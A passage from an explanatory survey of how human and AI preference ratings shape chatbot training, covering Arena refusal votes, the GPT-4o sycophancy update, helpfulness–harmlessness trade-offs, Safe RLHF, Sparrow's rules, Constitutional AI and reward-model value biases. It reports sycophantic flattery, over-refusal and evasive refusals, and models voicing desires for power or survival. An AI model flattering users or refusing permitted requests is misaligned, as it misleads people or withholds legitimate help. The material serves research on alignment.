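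Those demographic differences were statistically clear, but even small differences can be with thousands of raters. Using up to 16 of a rater's conversations to adjust for their taste in formatting improved predictions of their other choices by only about 1%. Raters in this dataset wrote many of their own prompts, so differences in topic may explain part of any difference between countries or political groups.

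### Changing the votes on refusals

The strongest preference on Arena was against refusals, and it had consequences for safety. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one model had usually declined a sexual or otherwise harmful request while the other had complied. Voters almost always chose the model that complied, which is not surprising because the person who votes also made the request.

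The researchers then reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of these pairs, making the refusal the chosen response, and trained a reward model on the altered data. They tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of several responses. A model trained on the original votes got 8.9% of the safety questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing 1,000 votes raised this to 46.2% and did not significantly change accuracy on the other subjects. Those votes were a small share of the data, since the two Arena releases they used held roughly 240,000 votes before filtering.

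Of these experiments on existing datasets, this one comes closest to changing only the raters. The prompts and responses stayed the same, but the choices changed as if people with a different attitude to refusals had voted. However, the researchers decided what the new choices would be. Real new voters would have disagreed with one another, and might have made the same choice as the original voters in some cases where a model had refused a harmless request. The researchers also didn't use the reward model to train a language model.

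Reversing the votes also changed the ranking of chatbots. Of the 30 models compared, 16 gained or lost at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who chooses a model by its Arena rank is therefore also relying on Arena visitors' views about which requests a chatbot should refuse.

### Users as raters

A company with a popular chatbot can collect ratings from its own users at almost no cost. Those ratings are not a random sample, because the users chose both to use the product and to rate a particular reply.

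Suppose 10,000 users each receive a reply that gushes over their weak business plan, and 6,000 are pleased while 4,000 feel uneasy. If 3% of the pleased users press thumbs-up and 1% of the uneasy users press thumbs-down, the company receives 180 positive ratings and 40 negative ones. About 82% of the ratings are positive, although only 60% of users were pleased. Even the pleased users may regret their enthusiasm after investing their savings, but by then they will have long since rated the reply.

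OpenAI had a problem of this kind with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, partly blames user feedback. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says such ratings can favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also lists other changes, including changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination.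 It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

This could happen without the main signal getting worse. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply gets the higher total reward as long as user feedback makes up less than a third of that total. Above that share, training favours the flattering reply.

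Users' approval helped to shape the model, and it also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. In a trial before the launch, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

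The expert testers' unease suggests that different raters might have caught the problem, but the testers differed from most users in their task as well as their background. The testers were examining a new model for faults, while most users were trying to get something done. Users who give a thumbs-up are also rating a single reply, without comparing it with a more honest one. OpenAI's account gives no results for the update without the user-feedback signal, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings and how much from the other changes.

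## Asking about helpfulness and asking about harmlessness

A developer can reverse raters' preference between two responses by asking the same raters a different question. Suppose a user writes, "My mother died last month and I can't get into her phone. How do I unlock it?" One response explains how to ask the manufacturer for access and describes software that gets past the lock. The other declines to help. Suppose 80% of raters choose the detailed answer when asked which response is more helpful, but only 25% choose it when asked which is less harmful, because the user might be lying and the phone might be stolen.

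If the developer collects equal numbers of both judgements without recording which question each rater answered, the detailed answer wins 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 1,500 ratings of this one pair. A reward model would therefore learn almost nothing from the pair, even though the raters had clear and opposite views on the two questions.

The number of ratings under each question also implicitly determines how much that question counts. The detailed answer wins about 66% of the time with three helpfulness judgements for every harmlessness judgement, and about 39% of the time with the ratio reversed.

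A developer that records the question can fit two separate rewards and choose the weight deliberately. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% share gives the detailed answer a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, on helpfulness. A 25% share puts it 1.10 behind on harmlessness. If w is the weight on helpfulness, its overall lead is

1.39 × w − 1.10 × (1 − w)

This is zero when w is about 0.44. Training favours the detailed answer if helpfulness gets more weight than that, and the refusal if it gets less.

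### Anthropic's two kinds of conversation

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. In a helpfulness conversation, the rater asked the model for help with any text-based task, such as editing a document or discussing a decision, and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In a red-teaming conversation, the rater tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so helpfulness conversations tended to become more helpful and red-teaming conversations more harmful.

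The first batch of data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Anthropic then added 74,000 more helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 more red-teaming comparisons.

Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but gave some guidance in longer instructions for the helpfulness task. They warned raters not to reward invented facts and told them that the model should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so a rater could choose a refusal as the more "helpful" response. Asking for honesty had limited effect, since raters often preferred responses containing broken web links.

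The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures of the two kinds of data, from all helpfulness to all red-teaming in steps of 10%, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, which means it had learned to score the wrong response higher. A reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements tends to give the higher score to whichever response does more of what the user asked, even if the user asked for help with robbing a bank.

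Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could do well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers increased the weight on harmlessness comparisons tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that the reward models may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the response accordingly.

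That is possible because the two questions came with different requests, which is also why the experiment can't show how much of the conflict came from the question alone. A larger reward model would not solve the problem of the mother's phone, where raters gave opposite answers about the same request.

### How the question led to evasive refusals

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. This is a form of over-refusal, in which a model declines or deflects requests it could safely answer.

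Bai and colleagues blame part of the problem on having raters pick the more harmful response. If a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, the model could give instructions, write "I can't answer that", or refuse while explaining why and suggesting ways to deal with the barking. Raters looking for the more harmful response would pick the instructions over either refusal, but would have little reason to pick one refusal over the other. Anthropic also discarded comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference, so the data would contain little evidence that the explained refusal is better than the bare one.

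A bare refusal is also easier to learn, because the model only has to recognise that a request is harmful. The researchers found that their models had been overtrained on harmlessness and undertrained on helpfulness.

Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved this problem. The researchers could adjust the balance to produce models that avoided nearly every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged. But the balance only affects how readily a model refuses. To teach a model what a good refusal looks like, they recommended having raters choose the best response to a harmful request. Early trials of a similar method had gone badly because some raters found it confusing to provoke harmful responses while choosing the least harmful one.

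*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) later changed what raters were asked when comparing finished models. If two responses were equally harmless, raters were to prefer one that explained its objections over an evasive one. The model trained to be both helpful and harmless then had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over a purely helpful model than in Anthropic's earlier work. Its harmlessness score also fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because it became more evasive.

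They also measured harm with a model trained to predict how red-teamers would rate the success of their attempts, from 0 to 4. By that measure, the same language model became less harmful during training. The two measures used different prompts, but the contrast fits the researchers' explanation, since an evasive reply counts as harmless on the 0–4 scale, while raters following the new instructions prefer a thoughtful reply.

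The smaller lead over the purely helpful model is weaker evidence about the effect of the wording, because Anthropic had also switched to raters from a different company and improved the underlying models since the earlier comparison.

### One ranking with changing priorities

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters for a single overall ranking, so the raters had to resolve conflicts between criteria themselves. They told the raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, because any other order would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. In the final evaluation, they had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

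A rater would probably choose the detailed answer about the mother's phone under the training instructions, but might choose the refusal under the evaluation instructions. The model would then lose points in the evaluation for giving the kind of answer its training had rewarded.

A single ranking is simple to train on, but the developer can't later recover how harmful the rater thought each response was. To give harmlessness more weight, the developer has to collect the ratings again.

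Ouyang and colleagues initially asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but stopped because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use it. A toxic passage could hurt a chatbot user but help a researcher building a filter for toxic text. The team switched to narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

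### Two reward models

Meta kept the two criteria separate in training. For *Llama 2* (2023), raters wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, following different guidelines for helpfulness and safety. In the safety task, Meta also had each response labeled safe or unsafe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs it kept, and both were unsafe in 35%. In the other 18%, the rater preferred a safe response to an unsafe one.

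Meta removed every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer safer responses. If a rater considered the detailed answer about the phone unsafe but still better than a refusal, Meta would have removed that pair. The safety data therefore contain no direct evidence of when raters would accept some risk for a more useful answer.

Meta then trained one reward model for each criterion. It also trained the helpfulness model on some of the safety data, and helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of the safety model's data. Including these comparisons particularly improved the safety model's accuracy when both responses were safe. The table shows how often each model predicted the raters' choices, first on all test pairs and then on those where raters called one response "significantly better".

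| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety, all | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness, significantly better | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Safety, significantly better | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Each model did best on its own criterion, and neither fell below chance on the other. Anthropic's models did fall below chance on the other criterion when they were trained on only one kind of data. The helpfulness model scored only 1.7 points below the safety model on safety pairs overall.

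Meta attributes the differences to a tension between the two criteria, which may confuse a single model because it would have to recognise adversarial prompts as well as choose the better response. The figures don't test this directly, because they compare the two specialised models with each other and not with one model trained on all the data.

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so a developer with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety has to combine their scores. In a weighted average, a high helpfulness score can offset a low safety score. A developer who doesn't want that can use the safety score alone whenever it falls below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

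### A limit on expected harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit. Raters first labelled each response, marking it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, which scores harm, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

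The labels are needed because comparisons show only differences between scores. A rater who calls one response more harmful than another has not said whether either is acceptable. With the labels, Dai and colleagues could train the cost model to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the objective in a form that includes the usual divergence penalty:

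maximise: average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

subject to: average cost ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit on expected harm. To enforce it, training subtracts a penalty from the reward, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes as

reward − λ × (cost − τ)

The developer sets a limit on the model's average harm score, and training adjusts the penalty's strength, λ. Training raises λ while the average is above the limit and lowers it once the average is below.

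Suppose the detailed answer about the phone has a reward of 1.4 and a cost of 0.5, while the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1.5. If τ is zero, the model can give the detailed answer up to 75% of the time, although the cost model counts it as unsafe. The refusals bring the average cost down to zero, since 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1.5 = 0. Very safe answers to other prompts can offset unsafe ones in the same way. Lowering τ to −0.5 would lower that limit to 50%.

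Dai and colleagues wanted to keep the cost of every response below zero, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They adjusted the threshold to control how often the model gave harmful responses.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds. Raters judged 53% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. The final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness in human comparisons.

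Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable penalty, according to GPT-4's judgements. In theory, though, the best model under a given limit is also the best model for some fixed weight. That weight may not have been among the seven, or adjusting λ during training may help the model learn. Either way, with the adjustable penalty the developer doesn't have to search for the weight.

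Later work has tried to make the limit more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD, a 2026 method, constrains the distribution of costs and not just their average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also applies the limit during training, because some methods collect feedback by running altered versions of the model, which may be unsafe.

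Guarantees of this kind depend on raters' judgements of harm. If raters label too many harmless answers as unsafe, a model can meet its limit by refusing requests it should have answered.

### Changing the question but not the responses

Dai and colleagues also had raters give a single overall preference for each pair of responses from their first round. The raters agreed with one another 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% when judging helpfulness and 66.5% when judging safety. When the researchers checked a tenth of the judgements, they approved at least 90% of those made with separate questions, but less than 80% of those made with the overall question.

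The phone example shows why agreement can fall when the developer asks only which response is better. Two randomly chosen raters agree 68% of the time about which response is more helpful, and 62.5% of the time about which is less harmful. If half the raters decide which is better by judging helpfulness and the others by judging harmlessness, agreement falls to 50%. Dai and colleagues found a smaller drop, as one would expect if the two criteria favour the same response in many pairs.

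They then trained a model on the overall preferences with PPO. Its helpfulness improved notably, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question, because Safe RLHF also used a different training objective. The models with fixed weights also learned from separate judgements but did worse than Safe RLHF, so Safe RLHF's advantage probably came partly from how it handled the limit.

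Ali and colleagues' study compares criteria more cleanly, because participants rated the same responses for five qualities. The groups that differed on toxicity were not the ones that differed on helpfulness or emotional awareness, so a single question about overall quality would have mixed these differences.

Smaller changes in wording may matter as well. Coyne cites survey research showing that very small differences in how a question is worded can substantially change people's answers. He contrasts asking whether a response is offensive with asking whether it is offensive enough that the system should not be able to produce it. A rater could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second, but Coyne doesn't measure how often this happens.

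### Measuring refusals in both directions

The drop in harmful responses from 53% to 2.5% shows that Safe RLHF made Alpaca safer. However, this measure doesn't detect over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything would score 0%.

Over-refusal can be common even when a model handles harmful requests well. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the model refuses 95% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 95 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones, so about five in six of its refusals are mistakes. A test containing only harmful requests would not detect these mistakes. A reward model's training data would also cover them poorly if it came mostly from red-teaming, because it would contain few harmless requests with good answers.

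The models in Anthropic's and Dai's experiments date from 2022 and 2023, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current assistants. Movva and colleagues found the opposite problem in more recent preference data from Arena, where voters favoured compliance even with harmful requests.

Reversing some of those votes made a reward model far more accurate on safety questions, but a direct test of over-refusal would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. If the reward model scored a refusal above a useful answer to such a request, it would have learned from the reversed votes to favor refusals too broadly.

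Developers can also add safety data from another source instead of changing people's votes, as NVIDIA did with synthetic data for Nemotron 3 Nano. The balance between the added data and the human comparisons affects how often the model refuses, much as the balance between helpfulness and red-teaming data did in Anthropic's work.

### Splitting helpfulness into finer qualities

Helpfulness combines several qualities. A response can be accurate but too long, or friendly but wrong, and a rater who gives one overall judgement has to decide how much each quality matters.

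OpenAI's raters scored InstructGPT's responses for overall quality from one to seven and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it followed the user's instructions or invented facts. The yes-or-no answers showed that InstructGPT attempted the right task and obeyed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, and invented facts less often. Most other problems, including sexual content and harmful advice, were too rare for the researchers to find significant differences.

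OpenAI used these answers for evaluation and trained its reward model on overall rankings. According to Lambert, training on rankings is still common, and developers often keep ratings only as additional information. He names HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, both from 2025, as the largest recently released human preference datasets. NVIDIA created HelpSteer2-Preference to add comparisons to existing ratings, so developers can use both.

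Separate ratings can also show what goes into an overall judgement. The test for typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* depended on HelpSteer's separate correctness scores. An overall score alone could not have ruled out that typical responses were more often correct.

According to Coyne, DeepMind split harmlessness in a similar way in 2022 by asking raters whether a response broke specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters can answer such questions more easily than a general question about harm, but someone at DeepMind had to decide that financial advice was undesirable. A user who needs help understanding a pension may disagree, and a rater who agrees with that user still has to mark a useful answer as a violation.

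## Written principles, rubrics and models as raters

DeepMind wrote 23 rules, including one against financial advice, for Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions with the help of web searches. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used the rules to replace a broad question about harm with narrow ones that raters could answer more consistently. A language model can also apply a criterion once a developer has written it out in full, and models now do much of the rating.

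### Sparrow's rules

Raters for Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, did two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several replies. In the other, they were given a single rule, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it had. DeepMind trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement. The rule model takes the text of a rule and the conversation as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule, so one network can cover all 23 rules.

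During reinforcement learning, the reward was mainly the sum of the preference score and the average rule score, after rescaling both. Averaging reduces the effect of a single violation. If a reply certainly follows 22 rules and has a 1% chance of following the 23rd, its average rule score is still 0.96. To choose among finished replies, DeepMind multiplied a preference score by the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is 0.82 in this example. With either method, a reply that raters like enough can outscore others despite breaking a rule.

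People who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. But training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from distressing material. They also point out that many raters choosing the best reply had never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke the rules.

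The researchers compared the specific rules with a general one, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". Two raters judged each of 1,078 conversations against each rule. Raters agreed more on whether a conversation broke any specific rule about harm (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than on whether it broke the general rule (0.37).

Specific rules also seemed to help classifiers learn more from the same data. DeepMind trained one classifier that read each rule and another that predicted only whether a conversation broke any rule. Given a conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the first ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the second 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The classifiers also differed in how they produced their answers, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

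No list of rules covers every kind of harm. In at least 19 of 566 conversations where raters looked for harm in general, they found kinds that none of the specific rules mentioned. Rules about individual conversations also miss patterns that appear only across many conversations. A chatbot could obey the rule against stereotypes every time and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. On ambiguous questions from a test of social bias, reinforcement learning raised the average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, where zero means an even balance and one means always choosing the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have occurred because the trained model answered "I don't know" less often.

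### Constitutional AI step by step

Sparrow still relied on people to apply the rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model instead, though people continued to judge helpfulness. The model applied a constitution of 16 written principles. Part of the appeal was transparency, since it is much easier to read 16 principles than to work out what tens of thousands of ratings train a model to do.

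The method begins with supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful explains how. The researchers ask the model to criticise its answer using a random principle and then rewrite it. They repeat this several times and fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The resulting model already gives mostly acceptable responses, which preference training can then make more likely.

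The comparisons then work as follows:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. Another model, the feedback model, reads the prompt, both responses and one of 16 principles, chosen at random. An example is "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"
3. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two options become the label for the pair.
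4. A reward model trains on these labels together with human judgements of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

Anthropic produced 182,831 harmlessness labels this way and combined them with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons. A label of 70% for one response has the same effect as 70% of human raters preferring it. These fractional labels worked much better than labels rounded to zero or one.

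The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. This made it almost certain of nearly every answer, and training on those labels led to extreme responses, so they limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. Lowering a label from 99% to 60% reduces the reward gap it implies from about 4.6 to 0.41.

Models trained for too long still developed odd habits, such as telling hostile users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions and, after reading the responses, judged that this helped. With human raters, this change would have required new ratings.

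Drawing principles at random also weights each idea by the number of principles that express it, a weight that perhaps nobody chose. In the example of the father who drives at night, response A suggests a calm talk and response B advises the user to take his keys. Suppose a constitution has six principles about safety, under each of which the feedback model gives B an 80% chance, and four about respect, under each of which it gives B 30%. The average label for B is 60%. If an editor merges the six safety principles into one because they are redundant, the average falls to 40% and training favours A.

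### Specific and general principles

A developer also has to decide how detailed the principles should be. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, studied this with chatbot statements expressing any of five traits: a desire for power, survival, self-replication or an identity of its own, or a taste for risk. One reward model learned from labels based on four principles for each trait. Another learned from labels based on nine differently worded principles for choosing the response that was better for humanity. Both used the same prompts and responses, so any difference between them came from the principles.

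The specific principles worked slightly better on questions about these traits. The general principles came close on several, but on statements about identity their reward model rated the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has less to do with what is good for humanity. The general principles did better than the specific ones on more ordinary harms.

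For the five traits, general principles were useful with a reward model of 175 billion parameters but not with one of 52 billion. The researchers also used models of three sizes to write the response pairs. The reward model learned most from the pairs written by the smallest model, possibly because those responses were more varied.

The researchers then trained language models with reinforcement learning. A model that learned from the general principles and from human judgements of helpfulness was nearly as harmless as one trained with the original Constitutional AI principles, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles, because the prompts also differed. The labels for the general principles came from prompts about such desires, while the labels for the original principles came from attempts to provoke ordinary harms.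 When trained without any helpfulness data, the model became evasive.

Training on the general principles also made the models stop expressing views on almost anything, although none of the nine principles mentions political opinions. When asked whether it would say that society should welcome immigrants, one model replied that AI systems should not express opinions on social and moral issues.

That may be a sensible policy, but the feedback model, not the authors, inferred it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that a model fills in the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data. This interpretation may favour perspectives common in those data, and a developer may not notice until after release.

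### A constitution from a public sample

If principles guide training, people outside the company can help write them. Huang, Liao and colleagues tested this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States through a survey company and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race because the company did not track race.

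The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. Judging by that figure, though, the filter could exclude a large minority, whose wishes may differ from those of people who follow AI.

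Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that a constitution couldn't meet, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

Polis sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

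group-aware consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

This protects the smaller group. If two-thirds of participants belong to group 1, a statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. A statement with 97% support in group 1 and 64% in group 2 also has 86% support overall, but scores only 0.62. The cutoff was 0.723, so the constitution would include only the first statement.

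The formula also favours statements that hardly anyone disputes. If the two groups take opposite positions on a question, neither qualifies, and the model gets no guidance on it. Participants agreed on most statements, but the researchers set the cutoff to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that training would be likely to work.

The researchers then merged similar statements, partly to avoid giving repeated ideas extra weight, and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Coyne argues that a model applying such a constitution extends the judgement of the group that chose it rather than the developer's. This is only partly true here, because researchers wrote the opening statements, removed others, set the cutoff and edited the wording.

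About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on avoiding bad behaviour.

### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human helpfulness data, the prompts and the random seeds. The models scored almost equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a test of social bias, the model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. This fits that constitution's emphasis on accessibility, but the experiment did not test the effects of individual principles.

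Human raters scored the models almost equally on helpfulness. The models differed by 22 Elo points on harm, which was barely statistically significant and implies that one model won about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which model did better, because the score is labeled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its results table.

The models differed most clearly in how they handled sensitive questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. When asked whether to legalise murder, the public model was more likely to argue against it, while the standard model was more likely to decline to discuss it. The researchers chose prompts they expected to bring out differences, so these examples are weak evidence of how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

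With the public constitution, the model's answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model refused more often to give political opinions. People may want a chatbot to be impartial even if they have strong opinions themselves, so comparing its survey answers with theirs is a poor test of whether it follows their principles.

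### A rubric for one prompt

The principles in a constitution apply to any request. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt or type of task, usually with a weight for each criterion. For the user who wants their father to stop driving at night, a developer might write this one:

| Criterion | Weight | A: calm talk, lifts and an eye test | B: take the keys | C: ask whether he is unsafe, and leave the decision to him |
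|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers another way to get around after dark | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Suggests checking whether his driving is unsafe | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says that the decision is the father's | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Total out of 10 | | 8 | 0 | 5 |

A language model can mark each response against the criteria without comparing it with the others. The response's total is divided by ten to give its reward, which is 0.8 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. The developer can see why A scored highest and adjust the weights without collecting new judgements. For example, swapping the first and last weights would lower A's reward to 0.5 and raise C's to 0.8.

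The weakness of a rubric is that training ignores whatever it leaves out. A response that invents a local bus service gets the same five points as one that suggests a real service. B and the single line telling the user to be firm both score zero, although a rater might clearly prefer one to the other. A rater making an overall judgement can take such differences into account even if nobody anticipated them.

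Sparrow's results suggest that narrower questions can raise agreement between raters, but raters could agree on every item in a rubric and still dislike the response with the highest total score. A rubric therefore also needs the right criteria and weights to match what people want. Human comparisons can help find them, as they do in training RUBRIC-ARROW's models.

### What the principles leave undecided

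Even clear principles can favor different responses. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. The rater's principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce patients' anxiety. Depending on which principle the rater puts first, the best response may list possible illnesses, send the user to a doctor, or offer reassurance. Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to make such choices "alignment discretion".

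Raters' discretion has been compared to that of judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Courts develop their interpretations case by case and can correct earlier mistakes, but a rater's choice leaves no record of which principle prevailed. A model trained on many such choices can repeat them across millions of conversations.

Buyl and colleagues measured discretion in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. As *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarises, they sorted comparisons into three groups. In consensus, every relevant principle favours the same response; in conflict, at least two favour different responses; and in indifference, none clearly favours either response. A large share of comparisons involved conflict or indifference, so the written principles alone could not settle them.

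Raters also often chose one response when the principles all favoured the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary. Some of these choices are surely mistakes, but deciding which response a principle favours requires interpretation. A rater who chose against the principles may have read them differently or may care about something they don't cover.

Averaging over randomly chosen principles, as in Constitutional AI, doesn't resolve conflicts between them in a considered way. Opposing labels can cancel out, as the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness nearly did in the locked phone example. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and that these need far more human input.

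### The values of the model that judges

A model that applies principles may prioritize them in ways its developer never chose. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences could closely match the priorities of human raters, but reinforcement learning did not reliably pass those priorities on to the language model. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested without further training, all ranked the principles significantly differently from the human raters. These models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

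Reward models can also inherit values from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. They compared scores for words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", with scores for words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

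Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect a consistent preference. The difference was moderate. On average, the ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3, so they also favoured communion overall, but less strongly.

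Different training data cannot fully explain this. The same team had earlier compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from different base models, using identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and was surprisingly durable as they varied the source and amount of data.

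They traced it back to the probabilities that the original language models assign to these words. As in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for a word can serve as a reward. This is misleading for very rare words, however. If one model gives a meaningless fragment a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. For a word whose probability rises from 10% to 50%, it is only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the word's average probability under the two models:

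score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the word's probabilities under the two models. The fragment now scores almost zero and the common word about 0.48. On this measure, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

One-word answers reveal a leaning but not how much it matters in practice. A user asking for help with a spreadsheet is unlikely to notice whether the reward model favours freedom or love. It could matter more in advice about the father's driving, where one response stresses his independence and another his family's worries. Even then, human ratings of similar responses might outweigh the leaning.

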